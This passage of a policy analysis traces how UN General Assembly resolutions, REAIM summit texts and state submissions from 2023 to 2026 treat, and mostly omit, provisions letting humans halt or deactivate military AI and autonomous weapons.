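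In 2023, the Assembly had listed "the role of humans in the use of force" as a topic on which the Secretary-General should collect opinions. This resolution instead stressed the importance of that role "to ensure responsibility and accountability and for States to comply with international law". The Assembly thus affirmed for the first time in this series that humans should have a role, but it did not describe what they should be able to do.

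The resolution refers to the stop wording in the Secretary-General's report only indirectly, by inviting the parties to the CCW to take the report into account in the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The UN General Assembly also called on that group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025". The informal consultations planned for New York in 2025 were to cover the full range of views in the report, including proposals that the Geneva group had not yet discussed in detail. A diplomat could raise Mexico's or Pakistan's suggestion in either place, but the resolution gives neither suggestion more standing than the objections in the same 179 pages of submissions.

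Stop Killer Robots complained that "a small number of highly-militarised states" had demanded changes that greatly reduced the resolution's scope. The campaign did not name the states or list the deleted passages. It was mainly disappointed that the Assembly had not launched treaty negotiations, and it did not mention any deleted clause on deactivating weapons.

### Resolution 79/239 and the path of one phrase

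The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports an earlier committee vote of 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions. In committee, Russia and North Korea opposed the draft, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. China neither opposed the draft nor abstained, although it had not endorsed the Seoul Blueprint two months before.

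The committee vote brought a phrase from Seoul to a much larger group of states. The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) lists "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force" among the safeguards that states need to adopt. The wording matches Blueprint 9(e) except for the American spelling of "judgment". The resolution does not mention the Blueprint or the REAIM summits, but South Korea had hosted the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September and was one of the two governments behind the draft dated 16 October. Direct borrowing is by far the most likely explanation for the shared wording.

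The sponsors kept the phrase but changed the sentence around it. The Seoul Blueprint gave the measures as an example of "appropriate human involvement". The sponsors replaced that term with "appropriate safeguards", which appears in the Blueprint's preceding principle, 9(d), where it refers to malfunctions and unintended consequences. The resolution in effect merges the two principles, but it drops the reference to malfunctions and ties the safeguards to the "responsible application" of AI in general.

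This loss matters for a stop provision. A text that asks for safeguards against malfunction raises the question of what to do when a system malfunctions, and deactivation is one obvious answer. The resolution never uses the word "malfunction". The risks in its preamble are an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, the spread of AI to armed groups and the consequences of biased data. Some of these, above all escalation, could call for halting a system, but the Assembly did not make that connection.

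The sponsors also added that the safeguards should be consistent with states' "respective obligations under applicable international law". The word "respective" allows for states having joined different treaties. The phrase is part of a numbered principle in the Blueprint, but in the resolution it has a weaker position among the reasons in the preamble. The resolution's nine operative paragraphs do not address human control.

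The draft that the sponsors submitted to the UN General Assembly on 16 October has the same wording as the adopted text, in both the preamble and the operative part. Governments therefore removed nothing during the ten weeks in which the draft was public. If a stop clause was ever discussed, the sponsors had dropped it before the draft reached the committee.

Judging by the sponsors, such a clause was less far-fetched than the result suggests. The 22 states named on the draft included Luxembourg, which had asked for a kill switch in May; the Philippines, which wanted humans to be able to "deactivate, abort, terminate or interrupt" a weapon; Chile, which supported the draft CCW protocol; and the United States, whose own declaration mentions deactivation. By the day of the committee vote, the Dutch representative counted more than 60 co-sponsors. Several governments that had endorsed stop wording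 elsewhere were thus willing to sponsor a text without it. They may have thought that the wording belonged in the LAWS talks, since the new resolution was about AI in general and the report it requested was to focus on areas other than LAWS. The phrase from Seoul committed them to little, and governments repeated it in 2025.

### Why "decommissioning" does not fill the gap

Resolution 79/239's closest reference to ending a system's operation is "decommissioning", the last item in its list of life-cycle stages. The list is in the third paragraph of the preamble, where the Assembly sets out the resolution's scope without asking anyone to act.

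The first operative paragraph gives the list some legal meaning, because the Assembly affirms that international law applies "throughout all stages of the life cycle". A state therefore has to respect the law when it decommissions a system, but the paragraph does not require it to decommission any system or require that anybody be able to switch one off beforehand.

A defence ministry might decommission a system because it has proved dangerous. If investigators find that a type of drone mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles, the ministry can withdraw the entire fleet to prevent further attacks. But that decision comes too late to stop a drone already on its way to an ambulance. That drone is in the "use" and "operation" stages, which are also on the Assembly's list, and the resolution has no clause on halting or deactivating a system in those stages.

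## 2025: states' submissions, new resolutions and the change in the US vote

### What states asked for

In resolution 79/239, the Assembly had asked for a report on states' views of military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), dated 5 June, contains replies from 31 states and the European Union. The United States is not among them, nor are Luxembourg, the Philippines, Costa Rica and Ireland, although these last four had all asked in the 2024 report on LAWS for a means of stopping weapons.

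Three states used explicit stop wording, the top level of the test. Norway and Switzerland used functional equivalents.

| State | Systems covered | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | AI-based weapons and military equipment | Partial or complete deactivation, and emergency termination of a combat mission |
| Spain | AI used by its defence ministry | Disconnection or deactivation when a system shows unplanned or undesired behaviour |
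| Mexico | Autonomous weapons and other armed systems | A ban on weapons that have no way to cancel an unwarranted attack, and human decisions on override |
| Norway | Military AI systems | An interface with the means to take corrective action when a system operates in an unintended way |
| Switzerland | Military AI, above all high-risk uses | Safeguards that allow adequate human intervention |

Russia went into the most detail. It repeated its 2024 wording, under which either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" could deactivate a weapon. Among ways to reduce risk, it also listed "emergency termination of a combat mission at the operator's command", which is disengagement in the sense used here and clearly has a person giving the order. But Russia offered these as options. Its list of ways to exercise control also includes testing, limits on targets and trained operators,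 and it wanted each state to choose its own methods, so a government could follow the Russian paper closely without building an abort command.

Spain's wording comes from its defence ministry's own AI strategy, so it describes how Spain intends to run its own systems rather than proposing a rule for others. The strategy covers intelligence, logistics, cybersecurity and decision support as well as operations, so the Spanish clause is the clearest of the five on software that is not a weapon. If a targeting program in a Spanish headquarters began labelling ambulances as armoured vehicles, under the strategy there should be a way to disconnect it. The clause does not specify who would disconnect it, though Spain elsewhere wanted operators to be able to "intervene in case of deviations". Spain was also due to host the next REAIM summit.

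Mexico wrote that decisions on the "deployment, activation or override of armed systems" must remain with people. By itself, this rule would not require weapons to have an override. Mexico also wanted to ban weapons without "cancellation mechanisms", which would fill part of that gap because manufacturers would have to build in a way to break off an attack.

Norway's "corrective action" could mean shutting a system down or steering it back on course. Switzerland tied human intervention to system failures in one passage and to the whole period of use in another. Egypt and Indonesia mentioned intervention only in general terms, in a list with judgement, oversight and control, and neither said that people should be able to intervene in a system that is already running.

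Several governments that in 2024 had asked for a means of stopping weapons did not repeat the request in 2025. Pakistan had wanted a treaty rule requiring that users be able to interrupt and deactivate a weapon, and Italy had wanted mandatory deactivation mechanisms. Both discussed autonomous weapons again in 2025 without mentioning either idea, probably mainly because the Assembly had asked them to concentrate on other subjects. Neither government withdrew its earlier proposal.

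That explanation does not account for how supporters of the American declaration described it. Paragraph J of the revised text gives disengaging or deactivating a system as an example of how to respond to unintended behaviour. Italy summarised the passage as a commitment "to respond effectively", without the example. Lithuania named four of the declaration's measures but left out paragraph J. Israel, which had recently endorsed the declaration, drew on it and other guidance for a list of practical measures, which also omitted safeguards against failure. These governments had endorsed wording about deactivation but evidently did not consider it one of the declaration's main points.

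The Netherlands gave a reason to be wary of uniform rules. Under the heading "More human control does not ensure more responsible artificial intelligence", it argued that the right degree of control depends on the case, including on whether a system has to work by itself in a hostile environment. If reconnaissance drones had to shut down whenever their operators could not reach them, an enemy could ground a fleet by jamming its radio link. This counts against an absolute requirement that operators be able to stop a system. It counts much less against a requirement that applies only where a link exists, or one for software in a headquarters, where the operator can reach the off switch.

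Britain warned that AI would shorten decision times and might "require responses at machine speed". It expected accidents caused by malfunctions to need "new protocols and de-escalation mechanisms", but did not say whether those protocols should let anyone halt a malfunctioning system.

### How the summary lost the wording

The Secretary-General's 2024 report on LAWS listed "the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system" in its summary of states' views, but not in its conclusions. The 2025 report did not include this wording even in its summary. Its section on existing and emerging normative proposals, where such wording would be expected, has no clause on halting, disengaging or deactivating a system in use.

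In their submissions, Germany and Spain both listed "governability" among their principles and said they were following NATO. Germany defined it as "ensuring appropriate human-machine interaction and bias mitigation", while Spain's definition included disconnection and deactivation. The summary uses the German definition almost word for word.

The summary also omits human intervention from two Swiss proposals. Switzerland had asked for built-in guardrails that "minimize harm and allow adequate human intervention in case of system failures". The summary mentions guardrails only "to minimize harm". Switzerland had also wanted safeguards during use that would let people monitor a system and intervene. The summary keeps only the monitoring, much as the Seoul Blueprint had done with similar material.

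The summary does retain one phrase about disabling systems, which mentions measures "to securely disable systems at the point of retirement". This matches a Swiss proposal for preventing misuse or accidental reactivation of old equipment. The phrase covers only decommissioning, so it does not help anyone to stop a system in use.

The drafters probably left out explicit stop wording because they were condensing a long annex into a few pages. They seem to have chosen the broadest version of each principle, which is also the version least likely to contain a specific power such as stopping a system. Only three of 31 states had used explicit stop wording, but the drafters did include ideas that came from a single government. For example, the line that AI should not become a tool for "launching an invasion and pursuing hegemony" follows the Chinese submission.

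António Guterres made other points in the conclusions, which are his own. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans should make any decision on the use of nuclear weapons. He described human responsibility and accountability as the chief challenge. His only formal recommendation was that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

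The omission mattered because the Assembly based its next round of talks on the observations and conclusions in this report. Diplomats who read only the fourteen pages before the submissions would not learn that any state had asked for an off switch, although the Spanish and Russian wording is still in the submissions themselves.

### The Red Cross and the Global Commission

Organisations outside government also sent submissions, and some of the most expert did not ask for a stop capability either. In the summary of its views printed by the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross emphasised what users know before they attack. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, explain or predict. It also warned that an officer who relies only on a decision-support system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp".

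These proposals would reduce the number of attacks that need to be stopped. They would help less when an attack is lawful and predictable at the start but circumstances then change. If a school bus breaks down beside an arms depot after an officer has correctly identified the depot as a target, understanding the weapon better will not help unless she can also call off the attack.

The AutoNorms project, a research group at the University of Southern Denmark, studied the same weakness in decision-support systems. It argued that people under time pressure tend to trust a machine's recommendations even when they know it may malfunction, so the human role in a decision can shrink to "box-checking". AutoNorms wanted states to record problematic practices as well as good ones. It did not apply its argument to stop provisions, but the argument is relevant to them because an operator who trusts a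 machine too much is unlikely to switch it off.

The Netherlands launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 REAIM summit and asked it for short- and long-term recommendations. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies serves as its secretariat, and the British foreign ministry was among those that supported its meetings and other activities. The Commission published its guidance report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

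In its submission to the United Nations five months earlier, the Commission called for "context-appropriate human judgement" and appropriate human oversight of targeting. But it observed that autonomy tends to reduce or remove the human role, so human responsibility may have to rest on decisions that engineers and officials make earlier in the system's life about how everyone else will work with it.

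This is true of weapons that nobody can reach after launch, such as a submerged drone. But it is not an argument against stop provisions in general, because an abort command is itself a design decision, and the American guideline of February 2023 treated it as one. The Commission could have included an abort command in its examples of early measures, but it listed only human-centred safety by design, tests in which experts try to make a system fail, and clear chains of accountability.

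The submission mentions one idea that applies closer to the moment of use. Some commissioners and experts had discussed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" to reduce the risk of miscalculation when autonomous systems meet. If crewless patrol boats from two rival navies started circling each other, for example, such an agreement might require both sides to call them off. The Commission did not describe the agreement's contents, and in April it was still debating what to recommend.

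### The two resolutions of December 2025 on weapons and military AI

Governments discussed military AI in more places in 2025 than before. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note that discussions of autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York and that the Secretary-General published a first report on military AI. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch representative told the First Committee that the subject had "only grown in relevance" over the past year. The resolutions that followed barely changed the wording on humans.

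The Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 on LAWS by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Twice as many states voted against as the year before, and about half as many abstained. In the preamble, the Assembly again stressed the importance of "the role of humans in the use of force", with the same explanation as in 2024. It still did not say what that role is, and the phrase covers both a person who approves a target list and one who can recall the missile.

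The changes are in the parts about negotiations. In 2024 the Assembly asked the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva to finish "preferably by the end of 2025". In 2025 it set no date but asked for a completed set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also praised the Chair's rolling text, the successive drafts of those elements, as "a significant milestone". The Assembly thus gave the drafting in Geneva more political weight and left the drafters to decide what operators must be able to do.

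The Assembly also recalled the Secretary-General's 2024 report on LAWS, again without endorsing anything in it, so even states that had objected to the concept of human control could vote for the paragraph.

Resolution 80/58, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, keeps in its preamble the phrase about "human judgment and control over the use of force" from the Seoul Blueprint. It does not mention halting a system. The Assembly invited states to take the Secretary-General's report into account, and set up informal exchanges on it.

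Under the decision quoted by UNODA, states would meet in Geneva for three days in 2026 to share views on the report's observations and conclusions, including existing and emerging normative proposals. UNODA would then write a "factual summary" for the First Committee.

Some governments had wanted a good deal more than three days of informal talks. Singapore had said it would favour an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join and that usually meets over a longer period. Guterres had asked for a dedicated process to address the issue "comprehensively". The informal talks were easier to accept. South Korea, one of the two governments behind the 2024 resolution, had argued in its submission that discussions should "proceed incrementally". It thought binding rules were premature while states had no shared understanding of responsible military AI.

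Under the terms of the exchanges, a delegation could have proposed a stop clause, since "normative proposals" is a broad heading. But it would have had to introduce the clause itself, because the report's list of proposals, the natural starting point for discussion, did not contain one.

### The resolution on nuclear command

The third resolution, 80/23, concerns AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks through which leaders receive warnings, consult and send orders to the forces. Mexico was among the states that proposed the resolution, according to Japan Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates both this vote and the one on military AI to 6 November, but the Japanese report of the approval is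 dated 1 November, so the nuclear vote must have been earlier.

In the first operative paragraph, the UN General Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. "Demands" is the strongest verb in any of the texts examined here. Control over the systems is broader than control over the decision to use a weapon.

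Two older commitments that the Assembly noted in the preamble show the difference. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a policy of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". If an AI tool that filters radar data wrongly reported a missile attack, a president who acted on the report would still be in control of the decision under the Chinese and American formula. The French and British formula also covers the tool, because it informs the decision. The Assembly's demand covers the tool too if it is part of the command system.

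None of the three formulas requires that an officer be able to take the faulty tool offline. Oversight could mean that she compares its output with other sensors, which would be valuable, but the tool would keep sending alarms to everyone else. In this field, stopping matters mostly before a launch, since nobody can call back a launched ballistic missile. The useful powers would be to disconnect a source of false warnings or to cancel an order before crews carry it out.

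The preamble would have supported such a clause better than that of any other resolution in this group. The Assembly mentioned malfunction, intrusion, "hallucinations" and misleading outputs, and warned that they could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Somebody might want to interrupt technical failures like these, whereas an off switch would not address the dangers, such as arms races, that the Assembly had listed in its resolutions on military AI in general. Yet the Assembly asked for control and oversight without saying how to interrupt such failures.

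The Assembly urges nuclear-armed states, in the second operative paragraph, to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight. To operationalise control means to turn it into procedures, so a state could still supply the missing part by including a procedure for shutting off an AI component. A rule that two officers must confirm every order would equally satisfy the paragraph. The Assembly asked for details only on a voluntary basis and without prejudice to national security.

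Some members of the Global Commission regarded the integration of AI into nuclear command systems as a red line. Keeping AI out altogether would be simpler, because nobody would then need a way to switch it off. The Assembly did not go that far. It demanded control over systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", and so accepted that some systems already use AI or will do so.

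In the plenary on 1 December, 44 states again abstained, and Britain and the United States were among those that voted against, according to the United Nations press service. Both governments said they already maintained the human control that the resolution demanded. Britain had told the Secretary-General in April that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, and the American commitment of 2024 appears in the resolution.

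### The American and Russian votes

Resolution 80/58 passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Its predecessor had received 159 votes in favour and 2 against a year earlier.

The United States changed its position the most. In 2024 it was one of the 22 sponsors named on the draft of resolution 79/239, and in 2025 it voted against the follow-up resolution. Klare reports that it also opposed both AI drafts in the committee, as did Russia. Israel had also voted for the 2024 resolution, and in April 2025 it was still encouraging states to discuss military AI, provided that they kept the discussion "professional and non-politicized".

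The wording on human control is unlikely to explain the change in the US vote, because the draft that the United States had sponsored already included the phrase on human judgement and control. The new element was a small UN process, consisting of three days of exchanges and a written summary for the next session. The US government had also changed in the meantime, and work on the American declaration had stopped. A change in the US attitude towards multilateral talks on AI therefore fits the record better than a change in its view of human control over weapons, though the timing of the votes can only suggest this.

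Russia set out its objections in its submission to the UN Secretary-General, written before the 2025 draft existed. It welcomed the adoption of resolution 79/239, although it had voted against it. It argued that the Group of Governmental Experts was the best forum for military AI because the group takes decisions by consensus and balances humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It opposed "additional forums", which included the Geneva exchanges. It was harshest about the REAIM summits, which it called "divisive" and said could not serve as a basis for further work.

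Russia also rejected much of the vocabulary. It said that the idea of "responsible" use, promoted by Western countries, depends on criteria unknown to international law, and that terms such as "meaningful human control" generally have no legal bearing and only politicise the debate. Iran said that "responsible application" was too abstract for a field that needs exactness, and it wanted "peaceful application" instead.

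The complaint about abstraction has some merit, since a state can satisfy most of these phrases in several incompatible ways. Nobody can test whether human involvement was "appropriate" without first agreeing on what that means. A power to deactivate a weapon is much easier to check, because an inspector can ask to see the command work. Russia's own paper contains wording of this more concrete kind, but Russia did not suggest it as a replacement for the terms it disliked.

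The votes of December 2025 are therefore a poor measure of support for stop provisions, because Resolution 80/58 contained none. Its two most powerful opponents had both included such wording in earlier documents, Russia in its submissions of 2024 and 2025 and the United States in its declaration of February 2023, while many of the governments that voted in favour had never done so.

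## 2026: the A Coruña summit and the latest Assembly texts

The Pathways to Action, the outcome of the A Coruña summit two months after the Assembly's votes, is the most practical of the three REAIM texts. In paragraph 7, the REAIM governments declare that "the time has come" to put the principles of the Call to Action and the Seoul Blueprint into operation, and 21 paragraphs of advice follow. None of the 28 paragraphs has a clause on halting, disengaging or deactivating a system, though such a clause would have fitted better here than in either earlier text because practical advice has to deal with equipment and procedures.

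Paragraph 1 lists "loss of control" as a risk, along with miscalculation, bias and escalation, but does not define it. The term could mean that an operator loses control of a drone, because the radio link drops or the software pursues the wrong target, or that commanders lose control of a crisis even if every drone works as intended. The governments conclude only that they need "enhanced shared understandings" of such risks.

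### Before use

Most of the practical advice applies before deployment. Operators should take part in development and testing, and complete a training and familiarisation phase before operational use (paragraph 13). Developers should test each system in proportion to its risks and tie it to "defined use cases" (paragraph 15). An army that has tested a robotic supply truck only on desert tracks should therefore not send it through a crowded town. Paragraph 16 adds legal reviews of weapons.

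These steps could indirectly lead to a stop capability. Operators who join the trials may well ask for an abort button, and a military lawyer may refuse to clear a weapon without one. But testers check a system against its requirements, and the Pathways to Action does not require an abort button.

The gap is easiest to see in paragraph 14, on risk assessments. Governments should consider assessing a system's risks before they deploy it and should update the assessment as conditions change. They should also recognise the risks of "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that may appear only when a system operates in new surroundings or alongside other machines. The revised American declaration at least gives deactivation as an example of a response to much the same problem, whereas the response in the A Coruña text is an assessment. By definition,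 the assessors will have missed any unanticipated behaviour. If forty drones that flew well singly all converge on one rooftop when they fly together, a better assessment may prevent the next flight, but the crew still needs a way to stop the drones already in the air.

Paragraph 11 gives the strongest reason for a stop clause. The governments want everyone to anticipate advances that "may outpace assurance methods", the methods for showing that a system is reliable and secure. These advances include artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and "even" artificial superintelligence, which far exceeds them. If testing falls behind, armed forces will field systems with undiscovered faults and will have more need of a way to stop them. Testing can also fall behind for a targeting program or a loitering munition. An off switch might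 not work against a superintelligence much cleverer than its operators, but that worry hardly applies to these systems.

### During use

The advice barely covers systems that are already running. Paragraph 9 recommends a "responsible by design" approach from planning through "designing, developing, testing, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning". This list omits use, although the Assembly's own list of stages in 2024 included both "use" and "operation". Monitoring is the only item that clearly concerns a system in service. A ship's crew that watches on a screen as its crewless minehunter turns towards a ferry is monitoring the minehunter, but it also needs to stop it, and the list has no stage for that between monitoring and decommissioning.

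Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". In the Seoul Blueprint, governments had asked for "appropriate" human involvement without explaining how to judge it. They have now improved on that by listing factors, including the operational context, the software's function and technical characteristics, and its users' training and fatigue. A headquarters could use the list to justify a second officer on the night shift, a slower flow of recommendations or a pause button.

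Paragraph 12 is still general language on the three-level test. It addresses the judgement an officer makes with the software's help. If she learns ten minutes after approving a strike that the program confused two buildings, she has already made that judgement, and the paragraph provides no way to call off the strike.

Paragraph 19 comes closest to a stop provision. It advises armed forces to adopt operational requirements and procedures, including doctrine, rules of engagement where relevant, and "system/interface design". Rules of engagement could set out when a crew must break off an attack, and an interface could include a button for doing so. Norway had asked for such an interface in 2025. But the paragraph's stated purpose is "to ensure accountability for decisions", and a login screen that records which officer approved which target would meet it without helping anyone interrupt an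 attack.

The governments left much of the interface question to industry, inviting companies in paragraph 27 to proactively address "design challenges around human-machine interaction". Engineers may well regard an emergency stop as part of that work, but that would be their own interpretation, and a defence ministry that does not order such a feature is unlikely to get it.

Under paragraph 23(d), the last measure that could apply while something is going wrong, states should consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. If a navigation failure sent a crewless submarine into a neighbour's waters, for example, an admiral could use a hotline to explain that it was an accident. The neighbour would probably first ask whether the admiral could turn the submarine around. Without a stop capability, the admiral might have to say no, so the arrangement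 would work much better alongside the clause that the governments left out.

### After an incident

The text is specific again about what should happen after harm has occurred. Paragraph 18 says armed forces should keep audit trails and have mechanisms for reporting incidents and learning from them, and paragraph 20 adds digital forensics, after-action reviews and investigations. These measures can prevent later harm. If an anti-drone gun fires at a medical helicopter, a prompt report may persuade commanders to switch off every other gun of that type within the hour. That requires someone with the authority to give the order and guns that shut down on command, and paragraph 18 mentions neither.

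Paragraph 20 encourages "clear chains of command and control", which are part of the organisational arrangements needed to stop a military AI system. A clear chain tells an operator whom to ask for permission to abort. However, the governments wanted these chains to establish who is responsible for an operation, not who may end it.

Under paragraph 10, states and individuals should remain accountable for their decisions, "including both actions and omissions". Failing to stop a weapon could count as an omission, so this is the one place where the governments come near to treating stopping as a duty. But an officer can be blamed for an omission only if she was able to act. If the weapon has no abort command, blame would have to move back to the people who designed or bought it without one. Paragraph 10 allows for that, since it covers the whole life cycle, but the governments did not tell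 designers or buyers that leaving out an abort command would be a mistake.

### What the governments left out

The Pathways to Action is more detailed than the Blueprint but in some respects weaker. In Seoul, states had called for "appropriate safeguards" against malfunctions. The A Coruña text does not contain the terms "safeguards", "malfunction" or "human control". It also has no clause on nuclear weapons, the subject of the Blueprint's strongest passage on human control. The governments describe the new text as building on the two earlier ones, so they have not withdrawn any of this, but a defence official who works only from the newest text would miss it.

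They could also have drawn on existing wording for stopping military AI. In paragraph 3, they take note of the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, and "particularly States' contributions included therein", which include the deactivation clause from Spain, the summit's host. One sentence modelled on that clause would have filled the gap between monitoring and decommissioning.

### Who endorsed the Pathways

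Thirty-five of the 85 countries at the summit signed the joint declaration on 5 February, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026) counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and Spain's Foreign Ministry lists 45 in its undated *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Even 45 is well below the totals for The Hague (57) and Seoul (61).

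Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. As RSIS points out, this was the first REAIM outcome document without the support of at least one of them. (China supported the Call to Action but not the Seoul blueprint. Reuters wrongly attributed the blueprint, endorsed by about 60 nations "excluding China", to both earlier summits.) India, Russia, Israel, Brazil and South Africa are also missing from the Spanish list. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only Britain, France and Pakistan are on it.

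Several attendees and delegates cited by Reuters said that some countries hesitated to sign joint agreements because relations between the United States and its European allies were tense and their direction was uncertain (Waldersee, 2026). This may explain why some American allies waited, but it does not explain China's decision and is unrelated to the wording on human judgement.

The best evidence for the reasons behind the American decision is the US delegation's explanation, a few months earlier, of its vote against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI. Klare reports that the delegation objected to starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. An administration that takes this view has a reason to stay out of any joint text, with or without a stop clause.

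The missing clause is harder to explain given who endorsed the text. In their 2024 or 2025 submissions, at least nine of the 45 endorsers had asked for some means of intervening in or stopping a system: Chile, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Norway, Pakistan, the Philippines, Spain and Switzerland. Two more, Germany and Japan, had recommended self-deactivation. Some of these governments were writing only about autonomous weapons and may have thought a stop clause did not belong in a text that also covers logistics software, although Spain's own clause covers such software too.

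There may not be another summit at which to add the clause. The governments address paragraph 28 to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be another summit. RSIS argued that if there is one, it will need to move beyond outcome documents. That need not be bad for stop provisions, because a joint exercise in which crews practise aborting an attack could teach armed forces more than another paragraph would. However, an exercise would give later negotiators no wording to cite.

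### The June exchanges in Geneva

The informal exchanges that the Assembly had ordered in resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. They were open to states, the Red Cross, universities, civil society and industry under the terms UNODA published. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend.

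The absence of the United States was awkward because one of the systems under discussion was American. Participants heard from experts about the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. They also heard about software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many governments and civil society groups warned that such tools speed up decisions and leave less time for informed human judgement. They also feared that the tools would multiply the effects of errors and malfunctions, causing more civilian casualties and unintended escalation.

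These are the usual reasons for wanting a way to stop a system, but the remedies Klare reports were different. The most demanding was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Milder ones included exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Such a ban or pledge determines whether armed forces use AI for a task at all, while exchanging information leaves them free to use it as they like. A stop provision falls between the two, since it would let armed forces use the software only if somebody can interrupt it.

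Klare mentions no delegation that proposed this, but his article is a short account of three days of talks, so someone may have raised deactivation without appearing in it. The written factual summary that UNODA was to send to the First Committee for its autumn session is a better place to check. Even a single line there would be of some use, because the Secretary-General's 2025 summary left out the requests for an off switch, and diplomats would again see such a request.

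The participants did not agree on any remedy. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures, consistent with Russia's earlier submissions. Most participants thought further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next. Many participants insisted that humans, not machines, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Like the Assembly's nuclear resolution, this rule does not specify who can interrupt a faulty warning system.

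### The Assembly's autumn session

The First Committee had begun voting on its 2026 drafts by late October. 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026) reports a vote on small arms on 29 October, and The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports another vote on 2 November.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour. That number does not match any vote on the three earlier resolutions, so 2026 is by far the most likely year. It is probably the committee total, because the campaign's 2024 and 2025 headlines also gave committee totals. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records the committee vote of 6 November 2025 as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

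| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

If the 163 is the committee's total for 2026, support in the committee rose by seven after falling two years in a row. The rise is not evidence of what the resolution says about deactivation, because governments have supported these resolutions in similar numbers whether the Assembly was collecting opinions on the role of humans, as in 2023, or affirming that role, as in the two years after. The sponsors probably kept the familiar phrase and left the details to Geneva, but this is only an inference from their past practice. The committee's vote is also not final. The full Assembly passed the three earlier resolutions in December.

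The same caution applies to any 2026 drafts on military AI and on nuclear command, since the sponsors could have added a stop clause to either. The June warnings about errors and malfunctions gave the sponsors of the military AI text a new reason to consider one. The full Assembly adopted the nuclear text in December 2025 by only 118 votes to 9, and the United Nations record lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine. Its sponsors may have been more concerned with winning votes than with making the demand more precise.

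American votes are an even poorer guide to opinion on stop provisions in 2026 than they were in 2025. The United States cast the only vote against the small-arms draft, which had 178 votes in favour and had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞. It did not oppose every draft, since only India and Israel voted against the one on regional arms control. But because it broke a long-standing consensus on the illegal trade in small arms, its votes on AI texts are probably not a reaction to their detailed wording on human judgement.

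The committee had probably finished its work on autonomous weapons for the year by the time governments met in November to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Arab News, Russian opposition weakened the outcome of that meeting.

In early December, 75 countries that had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference at the United Nations with an appeal about AI. They called for nuclear weapons to stay under human control, as Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports. The appeal is not an Assembly text, and its call for human control counts as general language under the test. The nuclear powers, whose officers would have to exercise that control, did not attend.

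## Deactivation wording in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva has drafted a clause on deactivating a weapon, and no REAIM text or Assembly resolution contains such a clause. It appeared in the rolling text, a draft list of elements that the group's Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly from 2024 to 2026. The group adopted a final list by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the parties to the CCW took it up at their Review Conference in November.

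The group's more modest 2023 report recommended that states, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and that they train its operators. A commander applies such limits before launch. If she sends a drone to hunt tanks within a ten-kilometre square for one hour, she has followed the advice even if nobody can recall the drone when refugees enter the square.

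### The July 2024 draft

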